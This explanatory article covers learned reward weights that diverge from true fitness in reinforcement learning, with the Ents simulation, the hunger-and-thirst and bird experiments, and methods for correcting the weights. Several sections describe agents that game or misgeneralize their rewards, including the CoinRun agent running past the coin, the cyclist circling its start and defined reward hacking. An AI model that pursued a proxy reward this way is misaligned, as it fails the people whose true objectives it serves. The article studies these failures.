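# Learned reward weights that diverge from true fitness

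## What reward weights are and how they can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a numerical signal. At each time step the agent observes the current state (such as where it is, what it can see, and how much energy it has left) and chooses an action. The state then changes, and the agent receives a reward. The agent is not told which action was right, and an action's benefit or harm may appear only many steps later. The agent's way of choosing actions is called its policy, and it learns by changing this policy to increase its total reward over time. Most methods count later reward for somewhat less than immediate reward by multiplying it by a discount factor γ (gamma), slightly below 1, for each step of delay.

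Many agents also keep a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. An empty corridor that leads to a full larder has zero reward but a high value.

A reward function is the rule that turns what happens to an agent into reward. Usually a designer writes it once and it never changes, but some agents adjust their reward function from experience, and the adjustment can go wrong. Such an agent may keep valuing a resource that no longer helps it, or never learn that another resource is harmful.

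### The reward as a weighted sum

A reward function typically counts several kinds of event. Each kind is a reward component, x. The function multiplies each component by a number, its reward weight θ (theta), and adds up the results:

R = θ1·x1 + θ2·x2 + θ3·x3 + ...

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) describes a simulated ecosystem whose inhabitants, the Ents, learn from a reward of this form. The reward has seven components: food eaten, offspring produced, pain, and changes in the Ent's holdings of four "currencies", one of which is coins. Bailey found workable starting weights by trial and error: 0.3 for food, 1 for an offspring, −1 for an early death, 0.3 for a coin, and 0.1 for each of the other currencies.

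Suppose that in one time step an Ent eats one unit of food and picks up two coins, and nothing else happens to it. Then

R = 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.9

and two thirds of the reward comes from the coins. Cut the coin weight to 0.05 and the same step earns 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, three quarters of it from food. If only immediate reward counted, an Ent with a choice between one unit of food and two coins would take the coins under the first set of weights and the food under the second.

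Only the proportions between weights matter. Doubling all of them doubles every total but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Bailey therefore keeps the pain weight as a fixed reference for the other six, which can change.

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) simulates prey and predators that both have reward weights for eating, for acting, and for seeing prey and predators. The first generation's weights are random values around zero, so on average no event starts out good or bad, and any such tendency has to evolve.

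### Fitness, weights and behaviour

The coins in Bailey's ecosystem are useless to the Ents, and collecting them takes time and energy. They do harm mainly because an Ent that is chasing coins is not eating or mating. The population can withstand this when ten coins fall every ten seconds. Bailey then raises the supply towards a level at which Ents could spend so much of their lives collecting coins that they starve and fail to reproduce, even though the reward they learn from would be high.

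Fitness is the true measure of success, here survival and offspring. For an artificial agent, the designer's true objective plays this role. Fitness, the reward weights and the behaviour the agent learns from those weights are three separate things. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) formalises the distinction between fitness and reward. A fitness function takes the whole history of an agent's life and returns one number, while a reward function takes the agent's state at a given moment and returns the reward for it. The learning algorithm has access only to the reward. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a reward function as aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises fitness. Evolution produces this alignment slowly, with no clear fixed point at which it would stop.

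A reward component is overvalued if lowering its weight would raise the expected fitness of an agent that learns from the reward, and undervalued if raising its weight would do so. An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows both errors. Their agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another, and gains a point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions and sorted them by thirst penalty, meaning how much less reward a hungry agent gets when it is also thirsty. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, in what they call the optimal reward function. With no penalty, agents did markedly worse. At the other extreme, some reward functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that agents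 were thirsty far less of the time but did not eat often enough.

The right weight for a component can differ from what the component adds to fitness directly. Water adds nothing directly, but a weight of zero on thirst is still a mistake. A weight of zero can also be too high, as when an agent treats a poison as neutral and a negative weight would serve the agent better.

### When the reward is right and the behaviour is wrong

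An agent can have a good reward function and still learn to pursue something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which is what the designers want, and 0 for everything else. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which in training had always led to the coin. In goal misgeneralization, as this is called, the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal that the reward function never specified. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

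A raw success rate can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could plausibly explain the difference.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a starker case, in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When it was later paired with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and repeatedly received negative rewards, even though it could observe its past rewards.

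The forum post *Reward Function Design* proposes a mechanism for some of these failures. An agent that plans ahead often judges its plans by its learned value function, which training has fitted to the reward only in situations the agent has met. In new situations, the value function diverges from the reward.

An auditor can detect goal misgeneralization by recording reward in the new setting, because the reward falls. The same record would not reveal a wrong weight, since an Ent that puts too much weight on coins still gets high reward by its own weights, and the harm appears only in the counts of births and deaths. The remedies also differ. More varied training helped the CoinRun agent track its reward, but training Ents on more varied fields of coins would, if anything, make them better at gathering coins.

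### A weight is not a learned value

It is easy to assume that an agent which learns from its mistakes will sooner or later discover that a weight is wrong. The learning rule itself shows why it may not. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026) uses about the simplest version there is, in which the learned value V of an action moves a fifth of the way towards the reward r that the agent has just received:

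V ← V + 0.2 × (r − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error. If the coin weight is 0.3, V for picking up a coin starts at 0, rises to 0.06 after the first coin and 0.108 after the second, reaches about 0.27 after ten, and levels off at 0.3. If the coins then disappear from that spot, r drops to zero and each fruitless visit cuts V by a fifth, which corrects the outdated value.

If the coins stay where they are but are now slowly poisonous, in a way that no reward component registers, an agent that picks one up still receives the 0.3 it predicted. The prediction error is zero, so the learning rule makes no correction. With a coin weight of 0.9, V would settle at 0.9 just as smoothly. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* describes an instance of this in its own simulated population, where dividing in two can earn an individual reward, and so become more frequent, even when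 repeated division has bad ecological consequences.

Looking further ahead helps only partly. Singh and colleagues' agents use Q-learning, which compares the old estimate with r plus γ times the best value available in the next state. An Ent using this rule could learn that a life of collecting coins ends in starvation. But it would still judge that outcome by its own reward weights, 0.3 for each unit of food it missed and −1 for the early death, and enough coins can outweigh both.

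Correcting a weight therefore requires information from outside the reward. Bailey's rule for updating the weights does use a kind of prediction error. A mother passes on a higher weight for any component that has brought her more reward than expected for her age. On its own, this comparison could raise the weight of something useless as easily as that of something vital. It is connected to fitness because only Ents that survive and breed pass on their weights.

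Designers can also confuse weight and value by rewarding an agent for a means as though it were an end. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe an agent that must pass through a stepping stone, with a reward of −1, to reach a goal with a large reward M. It must then wait a long time before it can try again. If M = 20 and a round trip takes 100 steps, making the trip yields an average of (20 − 1)/100 = 0.19 per step, while staying on the stepping stone yields −1. Suppose a designer gives the stepping stone a reward of M/20 = 1 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. The trip then appears to yield 0.21 per step and staying on the stepping stone appears to yield 1, so the agent stays there and receives the lowest true reward available.

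### Proxy rewards, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

A proxy reward is a training reward that differs from fitness or from the true objective. Using one is often sensible. In chess, Van Roy points out, a designer can write down the true objective as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position, but few tasks are like that. Rewarding a simulated animal only for surviving offspring would be close to its fitness, but Bailey argues that the reward would come too rarely to learn from, since the animal would first have to complete a long series of unrewarded steps by chance.

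Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that lower, or fail to serve, the true objective (formal definitions are stricter). The worry is older than the term. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure it is the purpose they want. In 1998 researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen described a simulated cyclist that earned reward for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away from it, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Dario Amodei and colleagues listed reward hacking among five practical problems of AI safety in 2016, and the term has been common since.

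Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy in the United Kingdom, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. The law describes one way a proxy can go bad, in which optimising for a measure breaks its link to the thing it measured. Changes in the world can also break that link without any optimisation pressure.

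### The taste for sugar

Something similar has happened to the human liking for sweetness. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes the evolved rule as an instruction to eat sweet food at once. This rule worked well when food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit. Adaptations take thousands of generations to form, but mass-produced sugar arrived far faster. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* reports that only 9% of children and 19% of adults in the UK keep within the recommended intake of free sugars. Calorie-free sweeteners separate the taste entirely from the energy it used to predict, as *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* points out.

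The evidence leans towards sweetness being a reward in its own right rather than a learned prediction of calories, though the question is open to argument. Newborns respond to sweet tastes with pleasure before they have had much chance to learn what follows, and experience barely changes the liking. *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* (Čad, Appleton and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial that gave adults diets of low, regular or high sweetness for six months. Sweet-tasting foods supplied 10–15% of energy in the lowest group and 40–45% in the highest, but the participants' liking for sweetness did not change. It also did not change in trials of calorie-free sweeteners, which should have weakened a learned prediction of calories. This evidence has limits, because the six-month diets mixed sugar with sweeteners, several of the behavioural measures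 were secondary, and one of the review's authors works for Cargill, which sells sweeteners. *Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Childhood Obesity* also reports no consistent evidence that exposure increases liking in children or adults, though the studies it covers vary considerably in method.

The reward weight on sugar has diverged more clearly from health than from fitness in the strict sense, because much of the disease sugar contributes to appears after people have had their children. Yong and colleagues give a plain example of lost fitness in the male jewel beetle, which tries to mate with beer bottles rather than females because the bottles exaggerate the colour and gloss it responds to.

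Langosco and colleagues use the human appetite for food to illustrate goal misgeneralization, which is compatible with calling it a wrong reward weight. They treat evolution as the trainer and fitness as the reward, so a person who cares more about rich food than about descendants has learned the wrong goal from the right signal. If we instead treat the person as the learner, born with a liking for sweetness, the same appetite is a reward weight that evolution set for a different diet.

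## Choosing reward weights and a rule for adjusting them

Bailey found the Ents' starting weights by trial and error, which leaves open what makes one set better than another. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg gave a precise answer in a series of papers in 2009 and 2010. They judge a reward function only by how well an agent that learns from it ends up doing, and the function doesn't have to resemble fitness at all.

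### The optimal reward framework

The general statement comes from Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. It starts from an agent A, meaning the whole learner with its algorithm, memory and settings, and a set of reward functions that this agent could use. It adds a probability distribution P over the environments in which the agent should do well, and a fitness function F that scores a whole lifetime. Give the agent a reward function r, put it in an environment M drawn from P, and let it learn until its life ends. The record of that life is its history, h. The optimal reward function is then

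r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)], where M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

In words, r* is the reward function whose learner has the highest expected fitness, averaged over environments and over chance events within each life.

The formula contains two nested searches. In the inner one, the agent searches for a good policy during its life, and so learns facts about its own environment, such as which corner holds the food. The outer search compares reward functions across many lives, so it can capture only what the environments have in common, such as the need to drink before eating.

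The set of candidates must include the fitness-based reward, which the agent receives whenever its fitness goes up. The optimal reward therefore can't do worse than the fitness-based one, and the experiments show how much better it can do.

### Rewarding an agent for opening boxes

One experiment uses the same six-by-six grid as the hunger and thirst experiment, with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always holds food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent must eat in that step or the food escapes. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds one to fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which assigned numbers between −1 and 1 to the combinations of hunger and box status.

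In one version of the experiment, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, lives lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so agents could not gain fitness before step 10,000. The best reward function for this second version gave agents 0.5 for being fed with both boxes open and 0.3 with one open. Hungry agents usually received −0.05 per step, but only −0.01 when a box was half-open. That difference led agents to open boxes during the empty half of their lives, so they were already doing it when the food arrived. Agents with the best fitness-based reward received 0.5 when fed and −0.01 otherwise, and had to learn after step 10,000 that opening boxes led to food.

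The reward for opening boxes could also be too strong. Some of the 54,000 reward functions produced agents that kept both boxes open more of the time than agents with the best function did, but did not stop to eat.

Researchers disagree about the ideal behaviour in this world. Singh and colleagues, whose best agents ran back and forth between the boxes, argue that this beats waiting at one box in most environments, because the average walk is shorter than the average wait of ten steps. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, reply that waiting is better because a box will more often than not close before the agent could have reached the other one. Both claims about timing are true, since a few very long waits raise the average. The better choice depends on the distance between the boxes, with walking favoured at 5 or 7 steps and waiting at 15.

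### Rewarding an agent for trying something new

The second experiment in the 2010 paper has a larger effect and only two weights. A bird lives on a three-by-three grid made of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from there. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

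The reward has the weighted form used throughout:

R = θ_food · x_food + θ_new · x_new

Here x_food is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The second component is x_new = 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action repeated on the next step scores 0, and one last taken ten steps ago scores 0.9.

With the fitness-based weights of 1 for food and 0 for novelty, the bird ate an average of 1.09 worms in its life. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best weights found in the search, 0.147 for food and 0.989 for novelty, the bird ate 408.7. Under these weights, an action last taken ten steps ago earns 0.89 for novelty, six times what the bird earns for being fed.

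The fitness-based bird failed because its learned model of the world assumed that only what the bird could currently observe mattered. The model therefore predicted food wherever the bird had eaten before, and the bird got stuck. The novelty reward kept the bird moving systematically through the corridors, although it did not repair the model. The food weight still had to be positive, or the bird would have walked past the worms.

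### Why the best reward is often not fitness

In both experiments, the extra reward compensates for a limitation of the learner. The agent in the boxes world does not live long enough to find the best policy from fitness alone. The bird cannot see the worm or remember where it has looked.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this explanation by changing the limitation. They let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan, from 0 to 9, and searched for the best weights at each depth. With no planning, the bird acted at random whatever its reward. At a depth of 8 or more, it could foresee a meal from anywhere on the grid, and no reward did better than the fitness-based one. At the depths in between, the novelty reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as at least two extra steps of planning.

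They also compared the short-sighted bird of the earlier experiment with one that kept track of which corridors it had already checked. In the long run, the bird that kept track ate 0.115 worms per step. The short-sighted bird ate 0.075 with the best reward weights and almost none with the fitness-based reward, so good weights made up for much, but not all, of its limitation.

Novelty by itself adds nothing to the bird's fitness, but that doesn't make its weight of 0.989 wrong, and the same is true of the thirst penalty. In the hunger and thirst experiment, Singh and colleagues' best reward function gave 1.0 for being fed while thirsty and only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. This is backwards as a statement of what is good for the agent, but no reward function in the search produced fitter agents.

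By the same reasoning, a weight can become wrong even when the world stays the same. If the bird gains better eyesight and plans further ahead, a large novelty weight has nothing left to compensate for and may only distract it. Anyone who upgrades the learner should test the weights again.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

An older technique, reward shaping, adds bonus rewards to speed up learning. In its best-known form, potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), and the agent receives a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. The agent loses on leaving a state roughly what it gained on entering, so it cannot gain by moving in circles, and the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it.

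Singh and colleagues argue that this guarantee is also a limitation, because preserving the best policy is little help to an agent that can never find it. The short-sighted bird needs a reward that changes its behaviour permanently, but a shaping bonus loses its influence as learning goes on.

Dabney and Barto show how much the form of the bonus matters. In a three-room grid with a fixed goal, they first computed the optimal value function. Using it as the potential in a shaping bonus gave one of the best results in their comparison. Using the value itself as the reward did worse than a reward function made of random negative numbers, because the agent kept cycling through high-reward states and never went on to the goal. Van Roy's stepping-stone example shows the same mistake.

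### Adjusting the weights by gradient

Trying every combination of weights soon becomes impractical. Ten candidate values for each of the Ents' six adjustable weights would make a million reward functions, and scoring each one takes many simulated lives. A gradient rule instead calculates how much fitness would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that raises fitness.

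Dabney and Barto do this over whole lifetimes. A reward changes the agent's learned values, the values change its choices, and the choices change its fitness, so the effect of a reward on fitness is a long product of small effects. Their method works backward through the record of a life, adding up these effects, and then updates the reward function for the next life.

In the boxes world, the method needed 30 lifetimes to adjust the reward weights. Across 30 test environments, agents using the resulting reward function collected 13,833 units of fitness, compared with 13,374 for the best reward function from exhaustive search and 11,847 for a simple fitness-based one. In the hunger and thirst world, the method needed more than 100 lifetimes and came close to the result of exhaustive search, in minutes rather than hours.

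The method failed in several ways. A life with no fitness has no gradient, so the researchers had to nudge the reward at random until some agent managed to eat. The calculated effects tended to vanish or blow up over long lives, and the search could get stuck at a local optimum, a reward function that no small change would improve. The winning reward function in the boxes world did very well in some environments at the expense of others, where agents failed to learn, because the search was set up to maximise total fitness. A designer who cares about the worst environment has to include that in the fitness function.

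Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjust the weights during a single life. Their agent plans with a model of the world, and the reward weights are the only thing it learns. After each step, the rule is

θ ← θ + α(r·z − λθ)

where r is the true reward the designer has just received, α is the step size, and z is a fading record of how each weight influenced recent choices. If a good result follows choices that a weight encouraged, that weight rises. The λ term keeps the weights from growing without limit.

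Sorg and colleagues proved that the weights converge, typically to a local optimum, if the environment's statistics stay the same and the step size shrinks over time in a particular way. Shrinking steps are a drawback for an agent whose world may change, because the agent would correct its weights more slowly as it aged. In their experiments, they kept the step size α fixed.

### One gradient update, step by step

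Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the approach to agents that learn their policies directly from experience. Their agent alternates between updating its policy and updating a learned reward function. It updates the policy to earn more of the task reward and the learned reward combined, then updates the learned reward so that the updated policy earns more of the task reward alone.

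For example, suppose an Ent repeatedly chooses between one unit of food and two coins, and takes the coins with probability p. Its policy has one parameter, w, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), so p = 0.5 when w = 0. The weighted reward is 0.3 for the food and 0.3 for each coin. An outside observer measures the true reward, which is 1 for the food and 0 for the coins. Both step sizes are 1, and for simplicity the Ent learns only from the weighted reward.

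1. The Ent updates its policy. Its expected reward rises with w at a rate of p(1 − p) × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.075. So w goes from 0 to 0.075 and p from 0.5 to 0.519, which means the Ent now takes the coins slightly more often.
2. The rule calculates how the true reward depends on w. The expected true reward is 1 − p, which falls as w rises, at a rate of about 0.25.
3. The rule calculates how the coin weight affected w. There are two coins, so in step 1 each extra unit of coin weight would have raised w by 2 × p(1 − p) = 0.5.
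4. Multiplying the two rates gives −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125, and the coin weight drops from 0.3 to 0.175.

After a second round, the coin weight is about 0.05. Two coins now earn 0.10, compared with 0.3 for the food, and the Ent learns to prefer food from the third round on.

The coin weight then keeps falling past zero, but more slowly as the Ent collects fewer coins. Its final value depends on how long the process runs, so it does not measure how bad coins are. Step 3 also counts only the most recent policy update, so it could wrongly correct a weight that does harm now but helps after many updates, like the reward for opening empty boxes.

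Zheng and colleagues tested their full method on 15 Atari video games, where it beat the same agent without a learned reward on all 15, and by more than 10% on nine. The comparison somewhat favored their method, because they tuned the new agent's settings and left the ordinary agent's at their defaults. A second, cleaner test used five simulated robots, with the task reward delivered only every 20 steps and no tuning for each robot. The learned reward helped on four and hurt on one, a four-legged walker called Ant. When they trained the policy on the learned reward alone, it did about as well on three robots, better on one and worse on one.

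### Learning to ignore or reverse a harmful bonus

For someone with a wrong weight to fix, the most relevant experiment is by Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*. They start from a bonus that a designer has already written and that may be good or bad. The agent learns from

R = r + θ(s, a) · f(s, a)

where r is the true reward, f is the bonus for taking action a in state s, and θ is the bonus's weight, which can differ from one situation to another. The policy learns to maximise R, while the weights change to maximise the true reward that the policy earns. Researchers call this a bi-level problem, since one optimisation contains another.

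Hu and colleagues tried three ways of estimating how the weights affect the policy. The simplest gives the policy the weights as an input. The second traces the weights' effect through the latest policy update, as in the example above. The third also includes the effects of earlier updates.

The main test was cartpole, in which an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The true reward is −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. A helpful bonus added 0.1 for pushing in the direction that straightens the pole. All weights started at 1. They rose to an average of 1.5 with the second method and 1.8 with the third.

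The researchers then reversed the bonus, so that the agent lost 0.1 whenever it straightened the pole. An agent that simply added this bonus to its reward did badly throughout training. The second and third methods for adjusting the weights turned them negative and kept the pole up for around 180 steps, close to the result with no bonus. The simplest method reached 130 steps. When the researchers kept the learned weights and trained new policies from scratch, the misleading bonus became useful, and those policies learned faster and ended up better than the ones trained with no bonus.

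One of the comparison methods converted the harmful bonus into potential-based form, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged. This method also performed badly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review from August 2026, makes the general point that a bonus can seriously harm learning even if it leaves the best policy unchanged. The review also notes that methods like Hu and colleagues' have the drawback of adding an extra level of optimisation.

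A single weight is sometimes better than separate weights for each situation. When the bonus was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, a single adjustable weight learned faster and better than all three methods. It did less well when the bonus was helpful with the pole leaning right and harmful with it leaning left, because no single number suits both cases. One weight should be enough for an Ent's coins, which are useless everywhere, but a food that is nourishing in one season and poisonous in another would need more than one.

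These results depend on a true reward that the agent receives during training. Hu and colleagues' agent can discover that a bonus is harmful because the agent receives −1 when the pole falls. All the gradient rules need an outside measure like this, and they will fit the weights to it even if it is wrong. If the outside measure had counted coins, the rule in the worked example would have raised the coin weight.

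### Letting selection sort the weights

Selection can adjust reward functions without derivatives by repeatedly copying them with small random changes and keeping those whose agents do well. In Ackley and Littman's 1991 simulations, evolution set the network that agents used to evaluate their situation, and the agents learned how to act from those evaluations.

An experimenter who can measure fitness can also search for the optimal reward by selection. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) evolved small programs that calculated the reward in the hunger and thirst world. With only the agent's hunger and thirst as inputs, evolution found a better reward function than Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search, which could test only a fixed grid of values. Adding the agent's position improved the result slightly. Adding two or four random numbers unrelated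 to the task slowed evolution only a little, which suggests that the evolved programs came to ignore them.

When a population breeds and dies on its own, as the Ents do, nobody has to measure fitness. But adaptation is slow, because a whole life of experience is reduced to a count of descendants. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* criticises evolutionary methods for discarding the record of what the agent did at each step, and adds that running learning inside evolution takes a lot of computing. Bailey's rule, by which mothers raise the weights of components that exceeded their expectations, is meant to recover some of the lost information.

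A system published in November 2026 replaces random mutation with language models. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, keep a population of reward functions written as short Python programs, each paired with a policy trained on it. In every generation, they score every policy on every reward function. One language model, the Planner, uses the results to pick parents and describes in words what new reward functions to try. Another, the Mutator, writes the code.

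A reward function survives if its own policy scores higher on it than any other policy in the population, and higher than random behaviour. Selection uses no outside measure of success. The aim is variety, and the final populations scored 0.38 on the researchers' measure of how differently the policies behave, against 0.22 for a version without the Planner. One simulated cheetah learned to gallop backwards. In a card game, a controller that switched between 15 evolved policies was tested on ten tasks the policies had not evolved for. It beat policies trained specially for each task 62% of the time, with half as much training on those tasks. These results come from three runs in each of four simulated environments.

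The survival test in Habitats can let wrong reward weights through, because it selects rewards that an agent can learn to satisfy, whether or not satisfying them does any good. A reward for collecting coins would pass easily, since a policy trained on it would probably collect coins better than any other in the population. Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge the danger of unintended goals, and say that use outside simulations would require independent evaluation, human approval and a reliable way to stop the system and undo its changes.

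### Comparing the rules

A designer's choice depends mostly on whether and how soon anyone can measure fitness. The table leaves out methods that infer the weights from people's choices and so need human judgements instead of a fitness score.

| Rule | What it uses | Must someone measure fitness? | How fast it reacts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search (Singh and colleagues) | Average lifetime fitness under each candidate reward | Yes | Only when someone repeats the search | Misses good weights between the values tried |
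| Gradient over lifetimes (Dabney and Barto) | The full record of a life and its fitness | Yes, and its formula must suit the calculation | Once per lifetime | Gets no signal from a life without fitness; favours some environments over others |
| Gradient within a life (Sorg and colleagues) | The designer's reward after each step | Yes, continually | At every step, but more slowly if the step size shrinks | Settles at a local optimum |
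| Gradient through policy updates (Zheng and colleagues; Hu and colleagues) | The task reward in recent experience | Yes, during training | After each batch of experience | Copies any fault in the task reward; can miss delayed benefits |
| Selection on a fitness score (Niekum) | Fitness across sampled environments | Yes | Over generations | Fits the sampled environments and may not suit others |
| Natural selection in a breeding population | Births and deaths | No | Over generations, the slowest of these rules | Leaves a wrong weight in place while its cost in offspring is small |
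| Selection for learnable rewards (Bolouri and colleagues) | Every policy's score on every reward | No | Once per generation | Keeps rewards that are learnable but useless or harmful |

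## Testing the agent when a rewarded resource stops helping

Ent mothers use a rule that Bailey named RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation) to adjust the reward weights they pass on. Bailey tested it by making coins so plentiful that any population that kept chasing them would die out.

### The simulated population

The Ents live on a small patch of ground under constant light, which plants use to grow. Ents get energy by eating plants, other Ents, or cakes made from fruit. They use energy to move, grow and give birth. An Ent that runs out of fat burns its own body mass until it starves. At first, an Ent can live for at most 200 simulated seconds, and a newborn carries enough energy for about ten seconds. Any Ent can be a mother or a father. An Ent that has grown large enough and stored enough energy can become ready to reproduce, and it then gives birth when another Ent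 touches it. Each run starts with 100 Ents and 100 plants.

Fifty times a second, an Ent receives information from 17 lines of sight and 22 other readings, such as how close it is to starving and how many coins it holds. It then chooses actions such as turning, moving, biting or picking something up. A single neural network makes these choices for the whole population and learns from all the Ents' rewards. The network does not receive the reward weights as input, so two Ents with different coin weights behave alike in the same situation.

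The four currencies in the reward function represent different kinds of thing that one animal can give another. One is a cake that takes material and energy to make, one resembles grooming, one resembles a skill such as playing music, and the last is the coins. Food and coins both start with a weight of 0.3. The food and offspring weights can move between 0 and 1, and the currency weights between −1 and 1, while the pain weight stays fixed. (A table in the study's appendix gives the starting food weight as 0.25, so small changes in that weight are hard to interpret.)

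Before the tests, Bailey trained the network with these weights, supplying ten coins every ten seconds and restarting the world whenever all the Ents died. Training ended once the population could sustain itself and collected coins eagerly. During the tests, Bailey did not restart the world if the population died out.

### The update rule, line by line

For every component except pain, each Ent inherits a weight, θ, and a list of expectations, E(τ), from its mother. The list records how much reward mothers in the family line have typically had from that component by each age τ, with ages grouped into 20-second bins. The starting expectations came from a separate 10,000-second run, in which weights and behaviour stayed fixed while the expectations settled.

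The rule then works as follows.

1. At birth, the Ent sets a running total, A, to zero for each component.
2. At every time step, it adds the reward that the component has just earned.
3. When it gives birth, it looks up the expectation E(τ) for its current age.
4. It calculates the difference, Δ = A − E(τ).
5. If Δ is positive, it raises the weight by a fixed step β and the expectation by a fixed step α. If Δ is negative, it lowers both by the same steps. If Δ is zero, it leaves them alone.
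6. It copies the new weights and expectations to its offspring.

For example, suppose a mother aged 90 seconds has a coin weight of 0.3 and an expectation of 3.0, or ten coins. She has picked up only eight, so A = 2.4 and Δ = −0.6. If β is 0.01 and α is 0.12, her daughter inherits a coin weight of 0.29 and an expectation of 2.88. A mother who had picked up no coins would pass on the same numbers, because step 5 uses only the sign of Δ.

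Step size matters because lowering the weight also lowers the reward for each coin. If the daughter picks up ten coins by the same age, she earns 2.9, slightly more than the 2.88 expected, and the weight goes back up. If β were 0.02, her ten coins would earn only 2.8, and the rule would lower the weight again, even though she had gathered as many coins as the original expectation assumed. Bailey found that when β was too large, the weights always went to their minimum or maximum. The study therefore uses small steps, listed as 0.0114 for the coin weight, 0.0095 for food and 0.005 for offspring.

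### How many coins a population can survive

Before changing the supply during a run, Bailey measured how many coins were fatal. The Ents did not learn, and their weights did not change. The supply stayed constant at one of ten rates between 0 and 80 coins per ten seconds, with ten runs at each rate. Up to 30 coins did not affect a population's chance of surviving 10,000 seconds. At 50 or more, every population died out. Between 30 and 50, the risk of dying out rose with the supply.

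In the main experiment, the supply of coins started at ten per ten seconds and rose steadily at one of two rates. After 10,000 seconds, it had reached 107 at the slower rate and 150 at the faster one. In runs that lasted the full 20,000 seconds, it ended at about 204 and 290. Bailey compared six kinds of population, with different combinations of learning, genetic evolution and RULE. All six survived when the supply stayed at ten coins, so the extra coins account for the extinctions.

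| Population | Survived the slower increase | Survived the faster increase | Average time to extinction, slower and faster (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6,192 and 5,020 |
| Fixed behaviour, evolution | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4,940 and 3,920 |
| Learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9,970 and 7,925 |
| Learning, evolution | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8,930 and 5,940 |
| Learning, RULE | 8 of 10 (80%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | Most survived |
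| Learning, RULE, evolution | 9 of 12 (75%) | 0 of 12 | Most survived; 7,340 |

With fixed weights, learning kept populations alive about 60% longer, and they collected more coins in the meantime, but they then collapsed, sometimes abruptly. As Ents died, each survivor had more coins to chase, which led to more deaths.

With RULE, the average coin weight in surviving populations fell from 0.3 to 0.04 under the faster increase and 0.03 under the slower one. The food weight ended at 0.32 and the offspring weight at 0.97, so the rule had reduced the harmful weight and left the other two almost unchanged. Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer left food or a mate to get them. Most lived outside the area where the coins fell.

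A few populations with RULE died out anyway, in some cases after the coin weight had dropped almost to zero. Bailey attributes this to chance, which can kill off any small population. With only 10 or 12 runs per condition, the difference between 80% and 83% is not meaningful, but both figures are far above zero.

The coins never helped the Ents in this experiment. Their reward weight was too high from the beginning, an error that was tolerable until the growing supply of coins made it fatal. This is a slightly different problem from a resource that was once useful and then stopped helping.

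### Why learning alone did not save them

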